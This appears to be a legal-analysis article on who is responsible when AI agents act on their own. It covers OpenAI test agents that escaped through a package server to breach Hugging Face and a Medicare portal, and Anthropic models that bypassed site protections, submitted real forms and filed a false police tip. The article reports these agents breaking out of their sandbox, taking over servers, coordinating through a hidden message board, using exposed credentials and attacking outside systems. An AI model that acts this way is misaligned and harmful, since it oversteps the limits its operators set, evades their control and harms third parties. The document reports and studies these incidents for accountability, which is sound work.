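OpenAI confirmed the main facts. In a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), it said that its models were looking up answers and "took actions we did not intend". It told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Albanese had named three other Australian websites that the agents might have affected, but Marles said that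 the agents' visits to those sites appeared to have been normal and to have involved only public information.

Some later coverage makes the breach sound worse. *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), which relays a BBC report, says that the agent accessed "private data" from the Medicare system, probably meaning the non-public files. Bzh.life reports Marles as saying that the site held no personal medical data, bank details or patient histories. It also quotes Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University, who saw the case as a possible significant escalation from other recent incidents. His view is reasonable despite the minor damage, because nobody had asked this agent to hack anything.

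OpenAI found the Medicare case during a wider review it began after the Hugging Face attack. It also found activity on the websites of US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Census Bureau and the Department of Education. According to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian article based on BBC reporting, the agents had been looking for authorised sources of public information, and some tried to get past the sites' protections. OpenAI says the government data they reached was public. But agents republished some of the SEC's data on another website, which OpenAI had not intended.

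OpenAI also identified at least 53 incidents in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and transferred it elsewhere, although its task did not require this. The people affected were OpenAI's own customers. They had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company accepts that this permission did not cover what the agents did.

OpenAI first said that it had notified "dozens" of organisations. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the number had passed 100 by 26 September. Agents did not necessarily break into all of these organisations. OpenAI said that some might conclude that the information was meant to be public or that the model's access was harmless, while others might find a weakness they wanted to fix. Many asked OpenAI not to name them, so outsiders cannot easily check how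 serious the cases were.

### Forms, fees and a false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic published a report on more cases. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several in which a model worked around an obstacle. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview finished its calculations by exploiting a flaw that let it run commands on the server. Mythos 5 twice reached public data that the owners charge for, using access tokens that their websites send to every visitor. One of those cases happened while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for work, not in a test.

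Other cases were closer to clumsiness. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. According to the report citing the BBC, the US State Department said an Anthropic agent had filed 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's website, and that the department had processed none of them.

In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked the public for information about an unsolved homicide. The model filled in the form and claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank.

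The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying it told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic judged from the transcript that the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, but said that further analysis might change its view.

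The gap in the instructions is the obvious cause, but closing it might not have been enough. In another test, the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form. It accidentally submitted several because it wrongly predicted that another confirmation page would follow.

The tip did little damage. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) reports that the police site flagged it as spam, that it never reached investigators, and that the police found no sign of unauthorised access. The model acted without instructions, but it did not break in, since the form was open to anyone. CNA also notes that Pennsylvania's law on false reports generally applies to "a person" who knowingly gives them.

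Anthropic says that the cases it has found in these categories "had minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) quotes a White House statement that uses stronger language, referring to the "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Fraud normally involves an intention to deceive, which Anthropic thinks was missing in the Philadelphia case. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

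### What the incident rates measure

Two of the investigations give both the number of runs with an incident and the total number of runs, so a rate can be calculated for each. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). Anthropic's July search found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs (about 0.004%). These six runs made up three incidents, because four of them involved attacks on the same company.

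In AISI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for only one of the 10 runs, so the other nine must have involved Mythos 5.

| Tests | Runs with an incident | All runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 20.9% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 2.9% |
| AISI, five other models | 0 | 44 | 0% |
| AISI, all models | 10 | 122 | 8.2% |
| Anthropic, July search | 6 | 141,006 | 0.004% |

The overall AISI rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the two rates were calculated differently, so the ratio doesn't measure the relative danger of the tests. AISI's count included failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only cases in which a model got into a real system. AISI's figure comes from a single evaluation in which every agent had internet access. Anthropic's total covers all the runs in which it believed a model could have got online, even if the model never did.

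Both rates are also less reliable than they appear. AISI's runs were not independent, because later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left for them, so one agent's behaviour may have raised the count for others. Anthropic's July search missed some transcripts. Anthropic later found the January run among them, but that run cannot simply be added to the six because it was not part of the 141,006.

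Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to security and records from training. It found the same four incidents, comprising seven runs, or about one run in 69 million, and no others of similar severity. The rate was lower than in the first search because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, many of them from tasks that gave a model little reason or opportunity to attack anyone, not because the models had become safer.

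When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic designed the simulation to reproduce the conditions of the incident, so these rates show how the models react to those conditions, not how often those conditions arise.

The testers had told the agents to break into something and had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, so none of these numbers shows how often such incidents happen in ordinary use. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked its three main incidents. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

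This is a reasonable expectation for attacks as serious as the one through PyPI, but the Medicare and university cases show that an agent can misuse a system without being told to attack it. Calculating how often this happens during ordinary tasks would require the number of tasks the agents attempted as well as the number that went wrong. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 organisations counts only those it notified. One agent may have affected several organisations, several agents may have visited the same one, and the figure leaves out tasks in which nothing went wrong.

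## The view that absence of intent limits responsibility

FBI director Kash Patel told Senator Josh Hawley at a congressional hearing that the bureau needed to pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". The Associated Press report *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, published in the Los Angeles Times, also quotes Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official. Raj thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended their agents to hack anyone, and he expected prosecutors to have trouble attributing an agent's intention to its developer.

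Patel was talking about how the FBI should use its resources, and his other example was a criminal who alters a lawful model, so he did not say what the law requires of a developer whose own agent breaks in. But his answer fits the view that a developer that meant no harm should bear less responsibility and seldom face prosecution, and there are good arguments for that view.

Criminal law mostly punishes people for what they meant to do, knew they were doing or consciously risked. A driver who aims at a pedestrian and a driver whose brakes fail may cause the same injury, but only the first chose to cause it. Punishment is meant to condemn that choice and deter others from making it. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have chosen to attack Hugging Face.

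An accident also calls for a different response from an attack. The victim of an attack has to assume that the intruder will hide and come back, and it is harder for a victim to cooperate with a suspect. OpenAI, by contrast, came forward, investigated with Hugging Face and gave the company access to OpenAI's models without the usual safety filters, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

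Treating accidents as attacks could also discourage disclosure. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies' own searches, and a company's lawyers may advise it to search and publish less if its reports can become evidence against it. A company's report has already been used against it in a civil case. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), much of the complaint's account draws on OpenAI's technical report and METR's.

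However, disclosure is still incomplete even though nobody has announced a prosecution so far, which weakens the disclosure argument. In a letter described in CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*, Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents may never become public, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The argument is also better at justifying protection for companies that report promptly than for companies that meant no harm, since a developer that never checks its logs also has no harmful intent.

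### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

In everyday speech, "we didn't intend it" can mean that we didn't want it, didn't expect it or didn't think about it. Criminal law separates these meanings. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many US states drew on when they rewrote their criminal laws, ranks four mental states. The table applies them to a developer whose agent breaks into an outside system.

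| Mental state | Definition | A developer in this state |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Consciously wanting the result | Wants the agent to break in |
| Knowledge | Being aware that the result is practically certain | Runs the agent although it will almost certainly break in |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Knows of a serious risk and runs the agent without a good enough reason |
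| Negligence | Failing to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have noticed it | Overlooks a risk that a careful developer would have seen |

Proof of a more serious mental state also satisfies a law that requires a less serious one. If a crime requires recklessness, a person who acted on purpose also meets that requirement, but a person who was only negligent does not. A developer that denies wanting a break-in therefore denies only that it acted on purpose.

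Taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is also unjustifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the drafters' explanation that a person, such as a surgeon, may create even a substantial risk for a proper purpose. Developers can make a similar argument about security tests, because someone has to find out how well a model can hack before its public release.

But the purpose has to justify the particular risk. OpenAI had to switch off its cyber classifiers to measure its models' full ability. It is less clear why the measurement required a package server that gave the agents a possible route to the internet.

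### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its current text, in govinfo's *Title 18 § 1030*, lists seven kinds of offence, one of which has three versions. The prison terms below are the usual maximums for a first offence. They exclude the longer terms for deliberate damage that causes serious injury or death.

| Clause | Conduct | Mental state | Maximum term |
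|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Obtaining national security secrets, then keeping them or passing them on | Knowing access, reason to believe that they could harm the US or help a foreign nation, and wilful keeping or passing on | 10 years |
| (a)(2) | Obtaining information through unauthorised access | Intentional access | 1 year (5 in aggravated cases) |
| (a)(3) | Entering a non-public US government computer | Intentional access | 1 year |
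| (a)(4) | Fraud through unauthorised access | Knowing access and intent to defraud | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A) | Damage by sending code or commands | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B) | Damage after unauthorised access | Intentional access and recklessness about the damage | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Damage and loss after unauthorised access | Intentional access only | 1 year |
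| (a)(6) | Trafficking in passwords | Knowledge and intent to defraud | 1 year |
| (a)(7) | Threats against computers or data | Intent to extort | 5 years |

The longer terms for the first two versions of (a)(5) apply only if the offence caused one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000. Otherwise the maximum term is one year.

Clauses (a)(2), (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C) best fit the incidents of 2026. All three require intentional access, but none requires intent to harm. Intentionally entering a system without authorisation and obtaining information from it is enough to violate (a)(2). The clause covers any "protected computer", which includes almost any machine connected to the internet and can include machines abroad if their use affects US commerce or communication.

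The damage clauses go further, because a person who intentionally enters a system can be guilty under (a)(5)(C) even if the damage and loss they cause are purely accidental. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so it would include deleting a company's records, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in one of Anthropic's tests. "Loss" includes the victim's reasonable costs of responding.

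The courts settled early that intent to enter a computer is enough for a conviction. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the internet. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Morris*, he wanted to show that network security was inadequate. The program disabled many of the computers it reached. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove that he meant to cause the loss as well as to enter the computers. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit rejected this argument and upheld his conviction under an earlier version of the Act.

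Morris's program also did more than he wanted, but a difference in intent limits the use of his case as a precedent against a developer. He wrote the program to enter other people's computers, and only the damage went beyond his plan. OpenAI directed its agents at programs inside a test environment, so it did not plan the entry into Hugging Face.

Kerr, a legal scholar writing in the *New York University Law Review*, noted that most unauthorised-access laws require a person to know both that they are accessing a computer and that they lack permission. In the disputes he found, defendants admitted both and denied only that they had meant to cause damage. A developer whose agent escaped control would raise a new kind of defence by denying any intentional access.

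Prosecuting a company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is difficult even if its testing was reckless. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, said that the Justice Department has laws it can use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". The CFAA may not be one of them, because (a)(5)(B) covers reckless damage only when it results from intentional access. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that starting the agents amounted to intentionally accessing whatever they later entered.

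The Act also lets victims sue, but they have to prove the same violation. It specifically excludes claims for negligent software design, so a victim who thinks a developer built or tested an agent carelessly has to rely on other laws.

### The Computer Misuse Act

British law is even harder to apply to an accident. A person commits the basic offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, while knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years.

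The intent does not have to concern any particular computer, so somebody who releases a program to break into whatever it can find may be guilty. But an operator that expected its agents to attack only its own test machines did not intend them to enter any computer without permission.

Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, a program or data, and carries a maximum sentence of ten years. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. "Doing an act" includes causing one, so an operator could not escape liability simply because software carried out the last step. Section 3ZA applies a similar test to serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, or life in the most serious cases.

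None of these offences resembles clause (a)(5)(C) of the US Act, under which the damage can be wholly accidental. In Britain, an intruder who neither intended nor consciously risked any impairment would normally be guilty only of the basic access offence, or of the more serious section 2 offence (up to five years in prison) if they broke in to commit a further serious crime such as fraud. Both laws require that somebody intended to gain access, which is the point that matters most for developers.

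### The ruling on Amazon and Perplexity

Both laws also assume it is clear who accessed the computer. On 4 August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, addressed this question in a case involving an AI agent. WSGR's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to do so.

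Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose Assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. A 2016 ruling by the same appeals court, in Facebook v. Power Ventures, seemed to help Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under this ruling, a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with that party. Power Ventures had carried on after Facebook told it by letter to stop. A lower court ordered Perplexity to keep its Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued.

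The Ninth Circuit lifted that order because it thought Amazon would probably lose on its computer-crime claims. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion's central point, that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person". On that reasoning, the user rather than Perplexity had accessed Amazon. The judges reached the same conclusion under California's computer-access law. They also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, because they worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals.

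The ruling gives developers some protection when a customer sends an agent to a website, but it does not cover an agent that goes somewhere uninstructed. Perplexity's users had asked the Assistant to visit Amazon, but nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to visit Hugging Face, and no customer was involved. According to the opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit Reverses Injunction* (2026), the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on direction from its user, whereas OpenAI's agents worked for days and chose their own targets.

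The judges limited the decision to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon's website on the evidence before them, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other kinds of law. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, thinks that courts will now look more closely at what a provider does to help its users. He thinks a provider that does too much could become the one that accesses the site, though nobody yet knows where that limit lies.

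The "tool" reasoning could even count against OpenAI. If an agent is a tool and its user does the accessing, then OpenAI, as the only user of its test agents, accessed Hugging Face, though without intending to. Likewise, if a customer's agent gets round a website's block while doing harmless research, the ruling suggests that the customer accessed the site, although they may know nothing about it. Power Ventures had a letter from Facebook, whereas a customer may never see a refusal that their agent meets.

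At the oral argument, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" He also said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI, according to the Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. The court did not need to answer his question to decide the appeal, because it had found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon at all.

LASST's lawsuit may test some of this. It appears to be the first suit against OpenAI over the incident, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). It relies on the California law, which also applies to anyone who knowingly "causes" unauthorised access, so LASST need not prove that OpenAI itself gained access. LASST also cites a state law, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but that law doesn't obviously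 prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### A developer before and after its first incident

Before 2026, a developer could plausibly say that it had not expected its agents to leave a test and attack another company. At worst, it would have been negligent. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubted that a criminal case over the Hugging Face attack would succeed. He says in *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, that a company "would have to be at least reckless", which he explains as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway.

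Calo's explanation sets a higher standard than the *Model Penal Code* does, one close to the Code's definition of knowledge. A developer can consciously disregard a serious risk without being nearly certain of the result. His conclusion still seems right for the CFAA, but mainly because that law requires intentional access.

OpenAI's position is weaker than that of a developer with no warning. According to LASST's complaint, agents had used the package server to reach the internet by 26 May and took administrator control of it on 26 June. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports LASST's claim that the company knew its agents were running out of control. Hawley called the decision to continue testing "reckless".

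That depends on what the people who restarted the tests knew. If, as OpenAI says, the people leading the response did not yet understand the messages on the server, they may have been careless not to find out, but they did not consciously disregard the danger of an organised attack. They did know that something had overwhelmed the server, and a court might ask why they didn't wait for an explanation. LASST also quotes agents' reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", but this is evidence of what OpenAI knew only if somebody there had read it.

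Claiming ignorance becomes harder after the first public incident. Calo said OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent but later defendants could not, since proving that such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". OpenAI published its first account of the incident on 21 July, and the UK AI Security Institute was still running agents with open internet access a week later.

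A developer that has had only a general warning can also become aware of a specific risk through its own measurements. Anthropic now knows that two of its newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. If a developer with that result ran the same test on the live internet without a very good reason, it would probably be reckless, because it had already measured the risk. It would not have knowledge in the legal sense, because 30% is far from practical certainty. If its staff found an agent inside somebody else's system and deliberately left it running, they would know about the access from then on.

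A developer can learn from an incident only after discovering it. Anthropic didn't learn of its January intrusion until August, so the intrusion could not have made the company more aware before then. A legal test based only on awareness would favour companies that don't look for incidents. Negligence avoids this problem because it depends on what a careful company would have noticed, but it is mostly a matter for civil law.

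### What a developer's statement of intent can show

OpenAI has called its models' conduct "unexpected" and "unprecedented", and said that in the Medicare case they "took actions we did not intend". Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said in July that he strongly believed "there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

These statements are some evidence that the companies did not intend the harm, but their earlier actions are better evidence. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet and had told them to use only the specified flaws. A company that wanted to break into Hugging Face would be very unlikely to have done either.

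Delangue's statement has some weight because his company was the victim, but he could not have known firsthand what people at OpenAI had expected. He also did not say they had been careful. The Straits Times reports that on 31 July he wanted a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, although Hugging Face was not taking legal action at the time. The legal test does not require malice, and the court upheld Morris's conviction even though he had wanted to expose weak security.

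"Unexpected" goes further than "unintended" because it means the company did not foresee the risk. A court could check that claim against internal messages, earlier alerts and the decision to resume testing. If those showed that staff had discussed the danger, the company's later surprise would do little to limit its responsibility. Being surprised would not rule out negligence either, since a company can be surprised by something it should have expected.

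Even a sincere statement may be wrong, since a company usually knows least when it gives its first account. Anthropic's July explanation of its incidents, for example, was partly wrong.

Usage policies, the rules that developers set for their customers, are weaker evidence still. A ban on hacking suggests that the developer doesn't want its customers to hack, but a court can infer little from it about a test that the developer ran itself with safeguards switched off. Hugging Face encountered this difference when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. Their safety filters blocked the work, whereas "the attacker was bound by no usage policy", the company said in a remark quoted by The Record.

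A company's statements can also create legal trouble. Liu reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said in connection with the Senate hearing of 30 September that criminal laws traditionally depend on human intent, but that laws against unfair or deceptive business practices might apply. Those laws concern whether a company misled people, for example about its product's safety.

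Florida is already using this approach in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The state alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). These claims are unproven and concern harm to users, not to outside companies. But intent matters much less in such a case, because a violation of the Florida law counts as wilful if the company "should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. Each violation can cost the company up to $10,000.

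No court has yet applied such a law to a developer's statements about its agents. A court that did so could hold a company liable for assuring customers that its test environments were isolated when it should have known from its own logs that they were not, even though it never intended a break-in.

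## The view that the operator answers whatever it intended

Civil law often makes people pay for harm they did not intend. A driver who glances at a phone and hits a cyclist owes the cyclist compensation. Supporters of operator liability put companies that run AI agents in the same position. They argue that the operator chose to start the agent, stood to gain from its work and could have restrained it, whereas the affected party had no say. In their view, the operator's intent should matter little when a court decides who pays.

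A victim in the United States could argue this in several ways, but each has a problem when an AI agent causes the harm.

| Route | What the victim must show | Difficulty with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The operator took too little care, and this caused the harm | Nobody has settled how much care is enough |
| Employer's liability | A worker committed a wrong in the course of the job | An agent is not a worker and has no legal duties to break |
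| Strict liability | An unusually dangerous activity caused the harm | Courts put few activities in this category |
| Product liability | A defective product caused the harm | A model under test may never have been sold |

### Negligence and objective standards

A negligence claim is probably a victim's best legal option. The operator's intent doesn't matter, because a court compares what the operator did with what a reasonable operator would have done. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, the law professor who doubted that a criminal case would succeed, expects plaintiffs would have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Carelessness is hard to show while developers are still working out how to test carefully, although the practices that US agencies recommended in October may become a standard.

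Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should judge AI by standards of this kind generally. Many laws make liability depend on intent. AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a company might escape liability by using a program to do something for which the company would be liable if a person did it. They think that replacing a person with a program should not lower the care that the company owes to others.

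Ayres and Balkin propose two methods. One is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts already make a similar presumption about people, treating anyone who acts knowing that an injury is practically certain as having wanted it. The other method is to ignore intentions and assess conduct. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use a program. Higher standards that the law already sets, such as those for trustees and financial advisers, would still apply.

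Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that courts have a reason to consider a human defendant's state of mind that does not apply to a program. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that the state could not convict a man of making online threats unless he had some understanding that his messages were threatening. Without that protection, people might keep quiet for fear that a court would misjudge them. A program has no freedom to protect and does not censor itself out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

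This is persuasive for civil claims, where a company stands to lose money, but less so for crimes. A program cannot be frightened into silence, but a court would punish the researchers who run it, and fear of punishment can make them abandon useful work. Under the proposal, a company could commit a hacking offence through carelessness, even though the offence now requires intentional access. The two examples that Ayres and Balkin work through, defamation and copyright, are mostly civil matters, so they do not show how the proposal would handle this problem.

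Gervais and Nay reach a similar conclusion in a paper summarised by the law firm Jones Walker. They argue that courts cannot see inside a defendant's mind, so they already infer intent from conduct and attribute employees' knowledge to companies. The problem of autonomous machines therefore disappears, in the paper's words, "once legal intent is understood functionally rather than metaphysically". Inferring intent from conduct works well for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because their conduct leaves little doubt about what they were trying to enter. It works less well for OpenAI, because the company's conduct included trying to keep the agents offline.

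The victim of a careless operator could also lose a negligence claim if the harm was purely financial, whether or not AI is involved. Ayres and Balkin cite the *Restatement*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, for the ordinary duty to take reasonable care, which arises when someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm. American courts are much more reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. Hugging Face lost control of code and credentials and had to repair its systems, which a court might treat as losses of that kind.

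### A worked example of negligence

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard, Judge Learned Hand described negligence as a comparison of costs. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its cost, B, is lower than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a company wants to run a hacking test and could spend $500,000 to give the test its own package server with no internet connection. Without that server, an agent might escape, and outsiders would then lose $20 million. These figures are invented. The server is worth its cost if the probability of an escape without it is above 2.5%, since $500,000 is 2.5% of $20 million.

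The company has run 50 similar tests and knows of no escape, but that does not make the probability of an escape zero. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate by dividing the number of escapes plus one by the number of tests plus two. An agent then escapes during the 51st test.

| Invented figures | Before the first escape | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests so far | 50 | 51 |
| Known escapes | 0 | 1 |
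| Estimated probability for the next test | 1/52, or 1.9% | 2/53, or 3.8% |
| Expected loss (probability × $20 million) | about $385,000 | about $755,000 |
| Cost of the precaution | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Negligent to go without it? | No | Yes |

One escape roughly doubles the estimate, which is enough to change the answer even though the cost of the server and the company's intent stay the same. A judge or jury would weigh testimony rather than use Laplace's rule, and a first incident would probably count for more with them than the arithmetic suggests, because before it happens an expert can only claim that an escape is possible. An incident at another company can have the same effect if that company's tests were similar.

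The result also depends on how well the precaution works. If the separate server prevented only half of all escapes, it would save about $377,000 after the first escape, and a company that went without it would still not be negligent.

Negligence law counts what the company should have known as well as what it knew. If a competent search would have found two escapes among the first 50 tests, the estimate before the 51st test would be 3/52, or 5.8%, and the expected loss about $1.15 million.

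### The warnings before July

A court in a real case would have a record of what people noticed and when, but no such table. OpenAI's technical report describes three occasions before the attack when the company's staff or monitoring systems detected something wrong.

By 26 May, agents had found a way through the package server to the internet. OpenAI reports that around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and some internet access that the company did not allow. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated research task used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create a repository there. The repository would have been the most specific warning, but OpenAI does not report that the team noticed it. OpenAI has no evidence that the repository was connected to the later attack.

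On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning machines across its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The third alert came on 5 July, after the server had failed. This time, responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes showing that somebody had gained administrator control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and limited what agents could ask the server to do. On 6 July, it reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day.

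The June alert is the most damaging to OpenAI. While the test was still running, the staff who responded to it worked out that agents were using a shared server to exchange messages and as a route through the network, but nobody stopped the agents. Even if the people leading the response in July did not understand the messages, some staff had already connected the message board with the network activity. A plaintiff might ask the court to treat their knowledge as the company's, or could argue that failing to pass on the finding was itself careless, which avoids the question of what the company knew.

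OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The appeal to hindsight is also a reasonable defence, because warnings seem clearer to people who know what happened next than they were at the time. A hacking test is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking, so an alert during one is weak evidence that something is wrong. OpenAI also did a good deal between 5 and 7 July, and when the agents got out again, they used a flaw in the server that nobody had known about.

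The last point helps OpenAI less than it seems to. In a negligence case, the kind of harm usually has to be foreseeable, but not exactly how it happens. OpenAI's staff had just seen agents take over the machine that stood between the agents and the internet, so they could have suspected that there might be another flaw without predicting what it was. It would also have been fairly easy on 7 July to keep an internal test switched off until somebody had explained the traffic.

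Hindsight has a larger effect on the next step in the argument, from agents roaming OpenAI's own network to agents attacking another company. Nothing the responders are known to have seen pointed clearly to Hugging Face. The record therefore gives stronger support to the claim that OpenAI was careless to restart the tests than to the claim that anyone there should have expected an attack of this size.

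The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* goes further, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign would suggest recklessness, while missing one would suggest only negligence. The on-call advice of 27 June could support either reading, depending on how well the staff understood the danger.

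Warnings from outside the company also matter. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 counted 44 incidents. Because it came out before the attack, it is better evidence of foreseeability than later comments such as *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026). Helen Toner knows the company well from serving on its board, but she published the article a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The incident count would not decide a case by itself, because a plaintiff would also have to show that some of the incidents resembled an escape from a test environment, and that the people running OpenAI's tests knew or should have known about them.

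### Why an employer's liability does not yet reach agents

Under the rule of *respondeat superior*, employers are liable for wrongs that their staff commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and supervised those staff carefully. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, applied this rule to the July attack in the newsletter Transformer. He wrote that if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would be liable. His next sentence, which The Straits Times also quotes, says that the law treats an AI agent "very differently, at least for now".

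The comparison is powerful because few other facts would have to change. If 700 employees had attacked another company to get better results in a test that OpenAI had set them, OpenAI could hardly have defended itself by saying it had told them to use only the specified flaws. An employer is usually still liable when a worker breaks a prohibition to get the job done.

*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that an employer is liable under this rule only if the employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong such as trespass or negligence. Committing a tort requires breaking a legal duty. Software has no legal duties, so an agent cannot commit a tort for which its operator could be liable. The operator of an agent that chooses its own steps may therefore escape liability for an act that would make it liable if a junior employee had done it.

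The Institute proposes giving agents actual legal duties, so that courts can decide when an agent has broken one. It prefers this to having courts treat an agent's action as if a human had performed it, because that pretence may hide differences between people and machines. Ayres and Balkin's proposed presumption of intent comes close to such a pretence. Legislators could avoid the dispute by making the operator directly liable for what its agent does, without deciding what duties the agent itself has.

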